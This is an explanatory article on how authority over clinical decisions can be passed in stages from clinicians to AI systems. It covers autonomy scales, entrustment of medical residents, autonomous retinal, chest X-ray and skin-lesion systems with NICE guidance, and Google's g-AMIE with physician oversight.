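# Staged authority and human supervision for AI in clinical decisions

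## How authority over a medical decision can be divided between an AI system and a clinician

Under staged authority, an AI system takes over a medical decision step by step. At first the system only advises a clinician. Later it acts once a clinician has agreed, then it acts first and a clinician checks afterwards, and in the final stage nobody checks individual cases. Each stage has a fixed amount of authority and a fixed kind of human supervision, and moving to the next is supposed to depend on how the system performed. Regulators and researchers have usually classed medical AI as either assistive or autonomous, and the label affects who is liable for an error and who gets paid for the service. The arrangements in between are harder to describe. They raise the questions of how much supervision a hospital or regulator can safely remove, what evidence would justify removing it, and whether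 supervisors were catching errors in the first place.

### One renewal, from advice to full autonomy

Renewing a prescription is a small and very common decision. Suppose a 61-year-old man takes lisinopril, a tablet that lowers blood pressure, and his three-month renewal is due next week. Prescribers usually approve such a renewal, but a careful one first checks his recent blood-pressure readings, any other drugs he has started taking, and a blood test for kidney function and potassium. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and a high level can disturb the heart's rhythm. Now suppose a hospital specialist recently prescribed him spironolactone, which also raises potassium, and the AI system handling the renewal overlooks it.

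With advice only, the system suggests a renewal and the clinician decides whether to write the prescription. Nothing happens unless she acts, so stopping the renewal takes no effort, and if she reads the medication list she finds the mistake before the man takes a tablet. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) puts this arrangement at level 1 on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 4. It argues that a fault in the system should do little harm at this level because the clinicians can work without it.

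Under prior approval, the system prepares the prescription and a clinician must authorise it before it goes to the pharmacy. She can still catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. But she checks a finished answer instead of forming her own, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). A small change in the software can also replace the need for approval with a chance to veto. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, on which a level 5 system acts only if the user approves, while a level 6 system gives the user a set time to veto before it acts. If renewals go out at five o'clock unless someone objects, one can go out unreviewed because the clinician was busy.

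In retrospective review, the system sends the prescription first and a clinician checks it afterwards, perhaps the next morning. She can cancel it or telephone the patient, and the pharmacist may refuse to dispense it, but if nobody intervenes, the man gets his tablets. A mistake is then found a day late. That delay is probably tolerable for this drug, since potassium usually rises over days or weeks, but the same review of an injection in an emergency department would come too late to help that patient.

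A spot check is a retrospective review of a sample. If clinicians review one in twenty prescription renewals, a patient's renewal has a 5% chance of being checked, so the check does little for that patient. It helps later patients by exposing recurring faults. Even if reviewers recognise a fault every time they see it, the chance that they catch it at least once in n occurrences is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 51% after 14 occurrences and 90% after 45.

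Full autonomy means authority to diagnose, treat or prescribe without human review of each case. The pharmacist or patient may still object, and the clinic can switch the whole system off. But if the system overlooks a patient's spironolactone when renewing a prescription, no clinician is assigned to catch the error, so it shows up in the next routine blood test, in symptoms, or in statistics over many patients. In 2021, Festor and colleagues called the top level of their own scale, which has no human backup, unrealistic for drug dosing and questioned whether it would ever be desirable in medicine. A renewal system that hands hard cases to a doctor would be at level 3 on their scale, regardless of what its maker called it.

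This handover is called escalation. The system passes a case to a human because the case is uncertain, risky or outside what the system may decide. Some triggers are plain rules, such as a potassium result above a limit. Others need an estimate of the system's own uncertainty, which Festor and colleagues require at level 3. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* also uses escalation to distinguish "partially automated" medical decisions, in which the system decides but asks for human input in certain instances. Escalation would not have saved the man on lisinopril, because the calculation left out the spironolactone and so nothing about his case registered as difficult.

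A clinic can also test a system in shadow mode before giving it any authority. The system makes a decision on every renewal, but the clinic acts only on the clinicians' own decisions. It then compares the two records. In *From Agents to Governance*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say clinicians in leadership roles should require a shadow phase, with minimum performance thresholds, before a model reaches all patients. Each threshold is a promotion criterion, a result the system must achieve before it moves to a stage with less supervision. For renewals, an illustrative criterion would be an agreement rate (the share of the system's decisions that reviewing clinicians judge appropriate) of 98% over a thousand cases, with no dangerous drug combination missed.

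Demotion reduces an AI system's authority by supervising it more closely, narrowing its tasks, or turning it off. Cao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI agent writes discharge summaries. After the hospital changes its note template, the agent's accuracy falls below a preset threshold of 95%, so the responsible director restores the agent's previous version while technicians repair the new one. It is not obvious why the older version would handle the new template better. If the software can't be rolled back, staff disable the agent and write the summaries themselves.

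### How closely watched, and how much to decide

These stages differ in supervision, but a system's authority also depends on its scope, meaning the decisions, patients and settings in which it is allowed to act. One system might work without review but be allowed only to renew lisinopril at an unchanged dose for adults with normal readings and a normal blood test in the past six months. It would pass everyone else to a doctor, and its worst mistake would be to give a patient three more months of a drug they were already taking. A second system might be allowed to start, stop, combine and re-dose any blood-pressure drug in any adult, with a clinician reviewing every decision the next day. The second system has far more supervision than the first, but it also has far more authority because its scope is wider.

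The comparison would be less clear if the broad system had needed a clinician's approval before each action, because the clinician would formally decide everything. The system's actual authority would then depend on how often she changed its proposals.

Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, builds scope into the definition of autonomy. His framework, which nobody has yet validated, assigns a level to each task rather than to the device, because one product may read an X-ray at one level and plan treatment at another. Every task has a "clinical operating domain" that fixes the setting, the category of patient, the procedure, the contraindications and the time within which staff can still reverse the result. Festor and colleagues had similarly argued that a level of autonomy means something only for a given task in a given environment,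 using the example of a lawnmower, whose failures matter less than those of a car on a motorway. Two dimensions are enough for the lisinopril renewal, but *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 article on robots in clinical care, goes further and asks developers to report four side by side: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves it, overrides it and is responsible for it.

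### The resident and the car

Hospitals were handing over authority in steps long before they had AI. They do it with residents, the doctors in specialist training. ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*, set out the method. A training programme divides the work into entrustable professional activities, units such as the anaesthetic care of an uncomplicated patient, and supervisors decide for each activity how much independence a trainee gets. The scale has five levels:

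1. The trainee is present and observes.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts with a supervisor outside the room but quickly available.
4. The trainee acts with no supervisor readily available, under distant oversight.
5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees.

For medical students, level 3 has finer divisions, in which the supervisor double-checks all findings, double-checks only the key ones, or reviews the findings remotely, for example by telephone.

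One of the guide's worked examples sets out the scope of a task, the criterion for promotion and the condition for demotion in half a page. The task is a routine check-up, including taking the blood pressure, and it covers only patients aged 18 and over whose circulation is stable. A student may do it without a supervisor in the room only after making every measurement at least five times, satisfying an experienced observer at least twice and discussing one case with a qualified professional. The permission lapses after a year without practice.

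ten Cate and colleagues also separate two kinds of trust. An ad hoc decision lets a resident do this procedure on this patient this afternoon, because an experienced colleague happens to be nearby. A summative decision gives lasting permission, and they want it to rest on several sources of information and to leave a written record. Staged authority for AI leans heavily on the summative kind. The clinic sets a rule, and the rule applies to every patient who comes through the next day.

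The car industry supplied the other model. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines its levels by the roles that the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle have in driving and in the fallback when something goes wrong. The levels start at 0, with no automation, and rise through driver assistance and partial, conditional and high automation to full driving automation. The standard uses the term "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and other conditions for which the engineers designed the system. The system's design determines the roles, regardless of what people actually do. According to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the text that SAE shares with the International Organization for Standardization, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive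 cruise control is on is still the driver. In the same sense, a clinician who approves renewals without reading them is still the prescriber.

The driving scale has no level for retrospective review, a gap that matters a great deal for prescriptions. A car's fallback has to work in seconds, and reviewing a collision the next morning doesn't help anyone in the car, but many medical decisions can be corrected hours or days later. Festor and colleagues, who compare their levels with the driving ones, describe level 2 as continuous human oversight of changing doses. That description suits a drip in intensive care, but it doesn't specify whether a clinician sees a three-month prescription before or after it goes out. If the clinician sees it only afterwards, the man on lisinopril may already have taken some of the tablets.

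### The 2020 proposal for graded autonomy

Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak applied the driving-automation scale to medicine in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2020 comment in The Lancet Digital Health. They objected that dividing systems into assistive and autonomous leaves out clinically important degrees of autonomy in between, though they accepted that the division broadly captures the risk and found it useful for settling liability and payment. They proposed five levels, which *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation.

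The levels depend on three determinants of risk. The first is who monitors the patient and responds when something happens. For the renewal, that means whether the software or the practice watches the potassium after the tablets have gone out. The second is which backup decision-maker the design expects, and whether that person is available when the system escalates a case at, say, eleven at night. The third is how specific the medical domain, the health system and the patient population are. The first two concern supervision and the third concerns scope, so the proposal includes both dimensions but combines them into a single number.

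The folding has caused some confusion about the top of the scale. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak used level 5 to mean a system that works autonomously in any medical setting. They thought this unlikely in the near term because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for every new domain and population. Yet *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* already places IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, at full automation. Shujaat reserves the top level of his scale for a "highly restricted" domain. Both count a system as fully autonomous when it works alone on a narrow task, and by that definition the lisinopril system with no reviewer is fully autonomous too.

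The 2020 comment also proposed that a system should first be shown to be safe as an assistive tool, and that every system should go through a closely supervised pilot with clinicians as backup. It held clinicians responsible for decisions made with assistive tools and cited the American Medical Association's view that developers should be liable for the errors of autonomous ones. At level 3, between the two, liability would depend on whether the AI or the clinician who took over had caused the error. *When Doctors and AI Interact* doubts that the notion of autonomy is sound here, since a medical algorithm depends on the many people who shaped its instructions.

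### Where the comparison with a resident is weak

A resident who has earned level 4 in March is nearly the same doctor in April, but a developer can replace a model overnight. The new version may do better on average and worse on the one combination of drugs that the old one handled well. The evidence for the promotion applies only to the old version. Cao and colleagues' discharge summaries show that the model's surroundings can change too, even through something as small as a new template.

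A fault in an AI system can affect many more patients than a gap in one clinician's knowledge, because every copy of the system has the same fault. Suppose a resident handles 20 renewals a day and one patient in a hundred takes a drug that interacts badly with lisinopril. If she has never learned about the interaction, she makes the mistake about once every five days. If an update removes the check for this interaction from an AI system that handles 10,000 renewals a day across fifty clinics, the system makes the mistake about a hundred times on the first day. It would take five hundred residents to handle that many renewals, and because they have different gaps in their knowledge, one may notice what another missed. A second copy of the model, set to check the first, would miss the same interaction.

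In some ways, an AI system is easier to supervise than a trainee. If it makes the same mistake a hundred times in a day, a pooled sample of one renewal in twenty has an over 99% chance of including at least one instance, whereas fifty clinics that each check only their own renewals will see occasional isolated errors. A single repair also corrects every copy of the system, which no hospital can do for its residents. And a developer can test a model on thousands of hypothetical cases, while a supervisor has ten or fifteen minutes to probe a trainee's reasoning this way.

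Trust in a resident depends on more than skill. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) names four conditions: ability, integrity, reliability and humility, which means knowing one's limits and being willing to ask for help. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI tools used in health professions education, for tasks such as screening medical school applications. Its conditions are ability, integrity and benevolence. They do not include humility, the condition closest to what escalation requires.

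The reasons for granting independence also differ. Ten Cate and colleagues argue that trainees need some autonomy while a supervisor can still correct them, because a specialist who has never carried responsibility is a danger to patients after graduation. Hospitals therefore accept some risk during training to produce safer doctors. An AI system doesn't need unsupervised practice to learn the job, so the case for removing its supervisor has to rest on benefits to patients and clinics in speed, cost, access and perhaps accuracy. Licensing AI systems the way doctors are licensed would also require deciding whether a licence covers every version of the product or only the one that passed the test.

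## Image-reading systems that issue results without a doctor

AI systems already work with full autonomy on a few kinds of medical image. In American primary care, software reads photographs of the retina and indicates whether the doctor should refer a diabetic patient to an eye specialist. In English hospitals, software discharges people from the urgent skin cancer pathway if it labels their lesions benign. Other products write the chest X-ray report when they find nothing wrong. The retinal system received full authority in a single decision after one trial, whereas dermatologists checked the skin system's discharges for years before hospitals began to drop the check.

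### Diabetic retinopathy: one trial, then full autonomy

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and treatment works best when it starts early. Yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, which moves the examination from the eye clinic to the primary care office.

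A member of the office staff photographs each eye twice. One algorithm checks that the pictures are sharp and cover the right area, and prompts staff to retake them if not. A second algorithm looks for signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result. If the result is more than mild retinopathy, the software instructs the doctor to refer the patient to an eye care provider. Otherwise, it recommends another screening in a year, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. The software does not make treatment decisions.

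The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where existing staff ran the system after about four hours of training. Certified photographers also took stereo pictures of each participant's eyes, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the system's own images, and a scan that measures swelling at the centre of the retina. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs on an established severity scale, and Abràmoff and colleagues used those grades as the reference standard for judging whether the software was right.

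The researchers had usable results from both the software and the reading centre for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased people it flags) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) was 90.7%. The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure may lie a little below the target. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the people the reading centre had graded. Another 40 people had no completed grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

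Most of the 25 people the system missed had the milder forms. It flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33% to 73% of cases by the same severity standard.

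In an earlier laboratory study, an almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97%. The experts in that study graded the same flat photographs as the software, so neither could detect swelling that shows up only in stereo. Part of the ten-point fall came from a harder test, and part came from having office staff take the pictures instead of experienced photographers. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless readers know who supplied the correct answers and what those people could see.

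The FDA permitted the sale of IDx-DR on 11 April 2018. According to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), a law firm's summary of the decision, no specialist has to review its results. American clinics did not have to begin by having an eye doctor check each result, as the 2020 proposal for graded autonomy later recommended. The trial took the place of a shadow phase. The FDA permitted the system only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one model of camera.

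Because its scope is narrow, the software can miss signs of other eye diseases. It did not flag six of the 11 participants whose optic nerve had an enlarged cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or pigment changes that can point to macular degeneration. It was not designed to find either disease, but patients who are told their eye test was clear may not know that.

The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as innovative but exceptional. The same review cites the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have deployed the system. The best later evidence concerns attendance. In the randomised ACCESS trial, summarised in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. This benefits patients who would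 otherwise have had no eye examination, but completion rates don't measure whether the results are correct. The same article points out that without a clinician in the process, the system gets no continual feedback on its errors.

Widening the scope of these systems has meant running new trials. The maker's successor system, LumineticsGo, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company-funded study of LumineticsGo at eight primary care sites in 2023, with endpoints that the FDA helped shape. A competitor, AEYE Health, has also had its system tested. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of that system in more than 1,200 patients.

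### Normal chest X-rays and the choice of a threshold

Radiologists spend much of their time reading normal films. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% of preventive chest X-rays show disease, and warns that reading many normal films in a row may make a radiologist more likely to miss an abnormal one. ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, issues a report by itself only when it is highly confident that a film is normal, and a radiologist reads all the rest.

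*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* shows how such a selection can work, using a product from another company, Lunit. The software scores each film from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, including nodules, fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. The researchers subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 and called the result "normality". A film whose highest score is 12, for a possible nodule, has a normality of 88. The software would clear this film if the threshold were 85, but a radiologist would read it if the threshold were 90. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of clearing an abnormal film, but the software then clears fewer films.

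A hospital can test a threshold before relying on it. It can run the software on films its radiologists have already reported, which is a form of shadow mode, and count the abnormal films the software would have reported as normal. Radiologists can then approve each normal report for a while before the hospital lets the software send reports unsupervised.

The results at one hospital may not carry over to the next. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that nearly all cleared films are normal if most of the patients are ill. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* cites a Danish study of this type of software on films from emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, which found a sensitivity of 99.1% for abnormal films and a specificity of 28.0%. Only about 28% of the Danish films were normal. Out of 1,000 such films, the software would clear about 78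 of the 280 normal ones and six or seven of the 720 abnormal ones, so roughly one cleared film in thirteen would be abnormal. The article's own evaluation, of a different device, involved much healthier patients. That device had a lower sensitivity, catching 62 of 64 abnormal films, and it cleared 346 of 458 normal ones. Only two of the 348 films it cleared were abnormal.

A plain "no findings" label is much less safe than a strict threshold. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, an Oxipit product that labels a range of findings, on films from 1,470 patients, nearly all of them outpatients. ChestEye labelled 93 of the 263 abnormal films (35%) as having no heart or lung findings. That miss rate can't be applied to ChestLink, which is supposed to avoid reporting on doubtful films, but it suggests how much the safety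 of autonomous reporting depends on where the threshold is set.

Radiologists also disagree about what counts as abnormal. Some of the false alarms in the service evaluation involved old rib fractures or small, long-standing nodules. The software had detected real findings, but the radiologists had called the films normal because the findings needed no action.

### DERM and the dermatologist's second read

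England's National Health Service (NHS) has too few dermatologists for the number of people GPs refer urgently with suspected skin cancer. About 6% of those referrals turn out to be cancer. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is meant to remove some of the other 94% from the queue. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that fits on a smartphone. DERM then names the most serious diagnosis that crosses its threshold, even if a harmless one is more likely. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Otherwise, a hospital dermatologist reviews the case.

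When hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk began using DERM in 2021, a consultant dermatologist reviewed every proposed discharge within 48 hours and could overturn it. This "second read" was a form of prior approval, although the reviewers worked with Skin Analytics and the device's regulatory class did not require it. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reviewers overturned between 36% and 49% of the discharges up to October 2022, depending on the hospital and the software version.

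| Version of DERM, both hospitals | Proposed discharges | Overturned | Cancers among the overturned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, to April 2022 | 1,561 | 583 | 12 |
| B, from April 2022 | 1,783 | 734 | 0 |

Overall, the reviewers agreed with only about 61% of the proposed discharges. A clinic that gave systems more autonomy based on their agreement rate would have kept DERM under supervision indefinitely. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, reached the opposite conclusion because they judged DERM by biopsy results. Version B referred all 248 laboratory-confirmed cancers among the lesions it assessed. Hospital dermatologists discharged more than a third of the patients whom the reviewers had declined to discharge. This evidence suggests that the second read mostly added caution, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop it for low-risk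 lesions.

Their suggested terms for doing so were performance at or above the target sensitivity for skin cancer over at least six months at two sites. The targets were 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, the two more dangerous cancers, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and some precancerous lesions. (How much data such a criterion needs is a matter for the later section on promotion.)

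The change of version complicates their case. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out in a commentary under the same title that the company had modified the algorithm partway through. Version B cleared many more harmless lesions than version A, and no cancers were found among the cases it discharged. But its sensitivity for cancerous and precancerous lesions combined fell from 93.4% to 87.4% in Birmingham and from 94.9% to 89.5% in West Suffolk. Whether version B was safer depends on how much harm comes from sending home a patient with a precancerous lesion.

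Hospitals also had a practical reason to drop the dermatologist's review. In a pilot of 4,000 patients at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, DERM plus a company dermatologist discharged 21%. In its case study of the pilot, Skin Analytics estimated that the share could rise to 38% without the review, and said it would remove the review "based on performance". The hospital has since made autonomous discharge part of its service. According to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, the trust extended DERM to a second hospital after the first had assessed over 10,000 patients.

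### NICE's conditional yes

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and devices. Its draft guidance in *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before any NHS use. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years, with or without a second read, while the company gathers evidence. People with black or brown skin must have a professional review throughout that period, because the studies included so few of them. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't collect the evidence.

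The accuracy studies before NICE's committee differed slightly on whether DERM or dermatologists found more cancers. In one, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from images found 97.0%. In another, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients in person found 93.8%, but DERM cleared only 45.0% of harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 77.4%. Neither study formally tested for equivalence. The committee said only that it had no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than the doctors.

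NICE's assessors also estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read by a professional could raise that to about 98%. Among 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, the number missed would fall from three to about one. The company charges £17 for each case its dermatologist reviews, so if DERM marked a third of the 1,000 as benign, reviewing them would cost about £5,700, or around £3,000 for each extra cancer found. This excludes the cost of appointments that follow when a reviewer overturns a discharge. The price doesn't seem expensive for finding a cancer early, but the reviews take up dermatologists' time, and DERM is supposed to relieve the shortage of dermatologists.

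NHS England's response to the guidance, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, advises hospitals to consider a second read at first and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence" in how they have introduced it. It does not define "local confidence". NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests a second read for "an agreed number of interactions" and leaves the number to the site. Both are looser than the criterion Thomas and colleagues proposed two years earlier.

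NICE still considers it essential to have evidence on how DERM affects appointments, biopsies, waiting times and costs compared with dermatologists working from images alone, and on how accurate DERM is on black and brown skin. In March 2026 it moved a direct comparison of accuracy between DERM and those dermatologists from essential evidence to evidence that would help. It also asked for data from both autonomous and supervised use. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, only the company must produce this evidence, and individual hospitals need not take part.

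### Results from 2026

An independent study at a hospital trust in Greater Manchester gives the best reason for hesitation. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there from November 2024. Among the biopsied lesions, DERM had flagged 95.3% of the cancers, while the dermatologists' first-choice diagnosis was cancer in 88.5%. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the dermatologists had been suspicious enough to order all of those biopsies.

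The trust still had a person review every potential discharge. Reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. Four that DERM had called benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing human review may be premature.

Four in 311 is about 1.3%. At that rate, version B's 1,783 proposed discharges in the earlier study would have included about 23 cancers, but the reviewers found none. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The software may have changed again, the patients may have differed, or the trusts may have set it up differently, since each trust can adjust how DERM sorts risk. Any of these would be a reason for a supervised period at each new site.

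Thomas presented more encouraging results at a dermatology conference in the autumn of 2026. At two hospitals, 8,391 patients went through a pathway in which DERM-type software discharged benign cases without clinician review, according to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026). After exclusions, it discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. The researchers estimated that this saved 2,851 clinician hours compared with seeing everyone in person. They described missed cancers as rare and found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up".

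Autonomous discharge also removes a way of finding errors. When a dermatologist reviewed each discharge, they could still send a doubtful lesion for biopsy, which could prove DERM wrong. Without that review, a missed cancer is found only if the patient comes back, so some of the apparent improvement could be due to less checking.

The NHS is expanding DERM's use anyway. In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the software was going live across all 18 trusts in the region. Skin Analytics (2026) says that 25 trusts already use it and that it correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. If that figure refers to the lesions DERM clears, one in 200 of them is a cancer. About 94% of urgent referrals are not cancer, so discharging patients at random would be right about 94% of the time, which makes 99.5% look less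 remarkable.

The company is also widening the scope. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which works from an ordinary smartphone picture without a dermoscope and is intended for pharmacies and community settings as well as GP surgeries. The second reads in Birmingham and West Suffolk tested a different task, in which trained staff took magnified pictures of lesions that a GP already suspected.

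### Why images came first

All of these systems may tell a patient, without a doctor, that no further examination is needed now, but they must refer everyone else to a human. A false alarm usually leads to an extra appointment or a few more minutes of work for a radiologist, and sometimes to an unnecessary biopsy. The dangerous errors are therefore all among the people the software clears, so supervisors can know in advance which cases to check. Software that starts a drug has no default as harmless as referral for the patients it treats.

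The question also has to be narrow, such as whether a person has more than mild retinopathy, so that researchers can check the system's answers in a trial. Narrowing the question enough to automate it leaves other clinical work to someone else. A dermatologist who sees a patient in person, for example, can examine the rest of the skin, and NICE's clinical experts worried that people with harmless but painful conditions would leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis or treatment.

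A developer needs a reference standard to show that the software can beat doctors and not merely agree with them. Biopsy is the strongest standard used here, but doctors don't biopsy lesions that everyone thinks are harmless, so even in dermatology the "benign" labels rest largely on a doctor's opinion. Retinal screening relied on a reading centre that had better images than the software did. For chest X-rays, the standard is often another radiologist's report, which is a weaker basis for letting software issue results without a radiologist.

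High patient volume is a reason to let software issue results without a doctor, and it also makes the software's errors easier to measure. A region that sends thousands of people through the same software can measure its miss rate if someone keeps looking for missed cancers, whereas a clinic that sees ten suspicious moles a month could wait years for a single one. Thomas and colleagues want manufacturers to search actively for patients who return with the same lesion, and NICE suggests using the national cancer registry. Both methods would find a missed melanoma only after it had grown further. A second read of even a small random sample of discharged cases would find some of them sooner.

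## A diagnostic AI that takes the history but may not advise the patient

Most diagnosis begins with a conversation in which the doctor chooses each question based on the last answer, then tells the patient what is probably wrong. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), an AI system that interviews a patient by text chat with no doctor present. It may not tell the patient what the illness might be or what to do about it. A primary care physician later reads the system's conclusions, corrects them and decides what to tell the patient.

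AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. Earlier versions gave their conclusions directly to simulated patients and performed as well as primary care physicians or better. But diagnosing and treating individual patients is a regulated activity, and a licensed professional must be accountable for it. Vedadi and colleagues based their solution on clinics where nurse practitioners and physician assistants see patients themselves under a physician's supervision.

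### From the interview to the authorised message

The interview has three phases. First, g-AMIE takes a general history: the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has told it and uses the summary to choose the next question. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks questions that help tell those diagnoses apart. Finally, it gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

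Throughout the interview, g-AMIE must avoid "individualized medical advice". The term covers a diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms, history or test results, and any tailored recommendation of a treatment, test, referral or change in habits.

The language model is instructed not to advise patients, but worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may advise them anyway. A second component, the guardrail agent, therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. It makes at most three attempts per turn so that the patient doesn't wait too long.

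To test this check, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. The guardrail agent matched the final labels about 96% of the time. But the three students agreed only 80% of the time, and the final labels came from the two who agreed most. The 96% therefore measures the software's agreement with one reading of a rule that people apply differently.

After the chat, a third component writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections. It first fills in what the patient reported and any measurements, such as a temperature taken at home. It then uses these and the transcript to generate a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan. Finally, it drafts a message explaining both to the patient in plain language.

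The overseeing physician uses a screen that Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message. She then either authorises the message or, if the findings don't support a conclusion, asks for a follow-up consultation. The ten outpatient physicians who helped design the screen all wanted the SOAP format and access to the transcript.

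Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing. A patient could describe a stomach ache to g-AMIE at midnight, and the physician could read about it at eight the next morning. They contrast this arrangement with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so Mo can only hold as many conversations as its doctors can keep up with.

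A physician must approve the AI's advice before the patient receives it, as in the first phase of Utah's prescribing pilots. But she sees the AI's questions only once the interview is over, so she has to review the history-taking afterward.

### Sixty scenarios and three kinds of interviewer

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors, in a text-only version of the practical examination that medical schools use. Half of the 60 scenarios they prepared involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance.

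The same actor played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both groups worked under the same ban on advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted the interviews. Finally, 19 independent physicians who had the correct answers rated the results.

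| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted by the overseer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
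| Favourable rating for the combined result after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The actors also preferred g-AMIE, rating it higher for empathy, listening and putting them at ease. The diagnostic accuracy figures come from a Google model that compared each note with the scenario's answer, but the physicians' ratings put the three groups in the same order.

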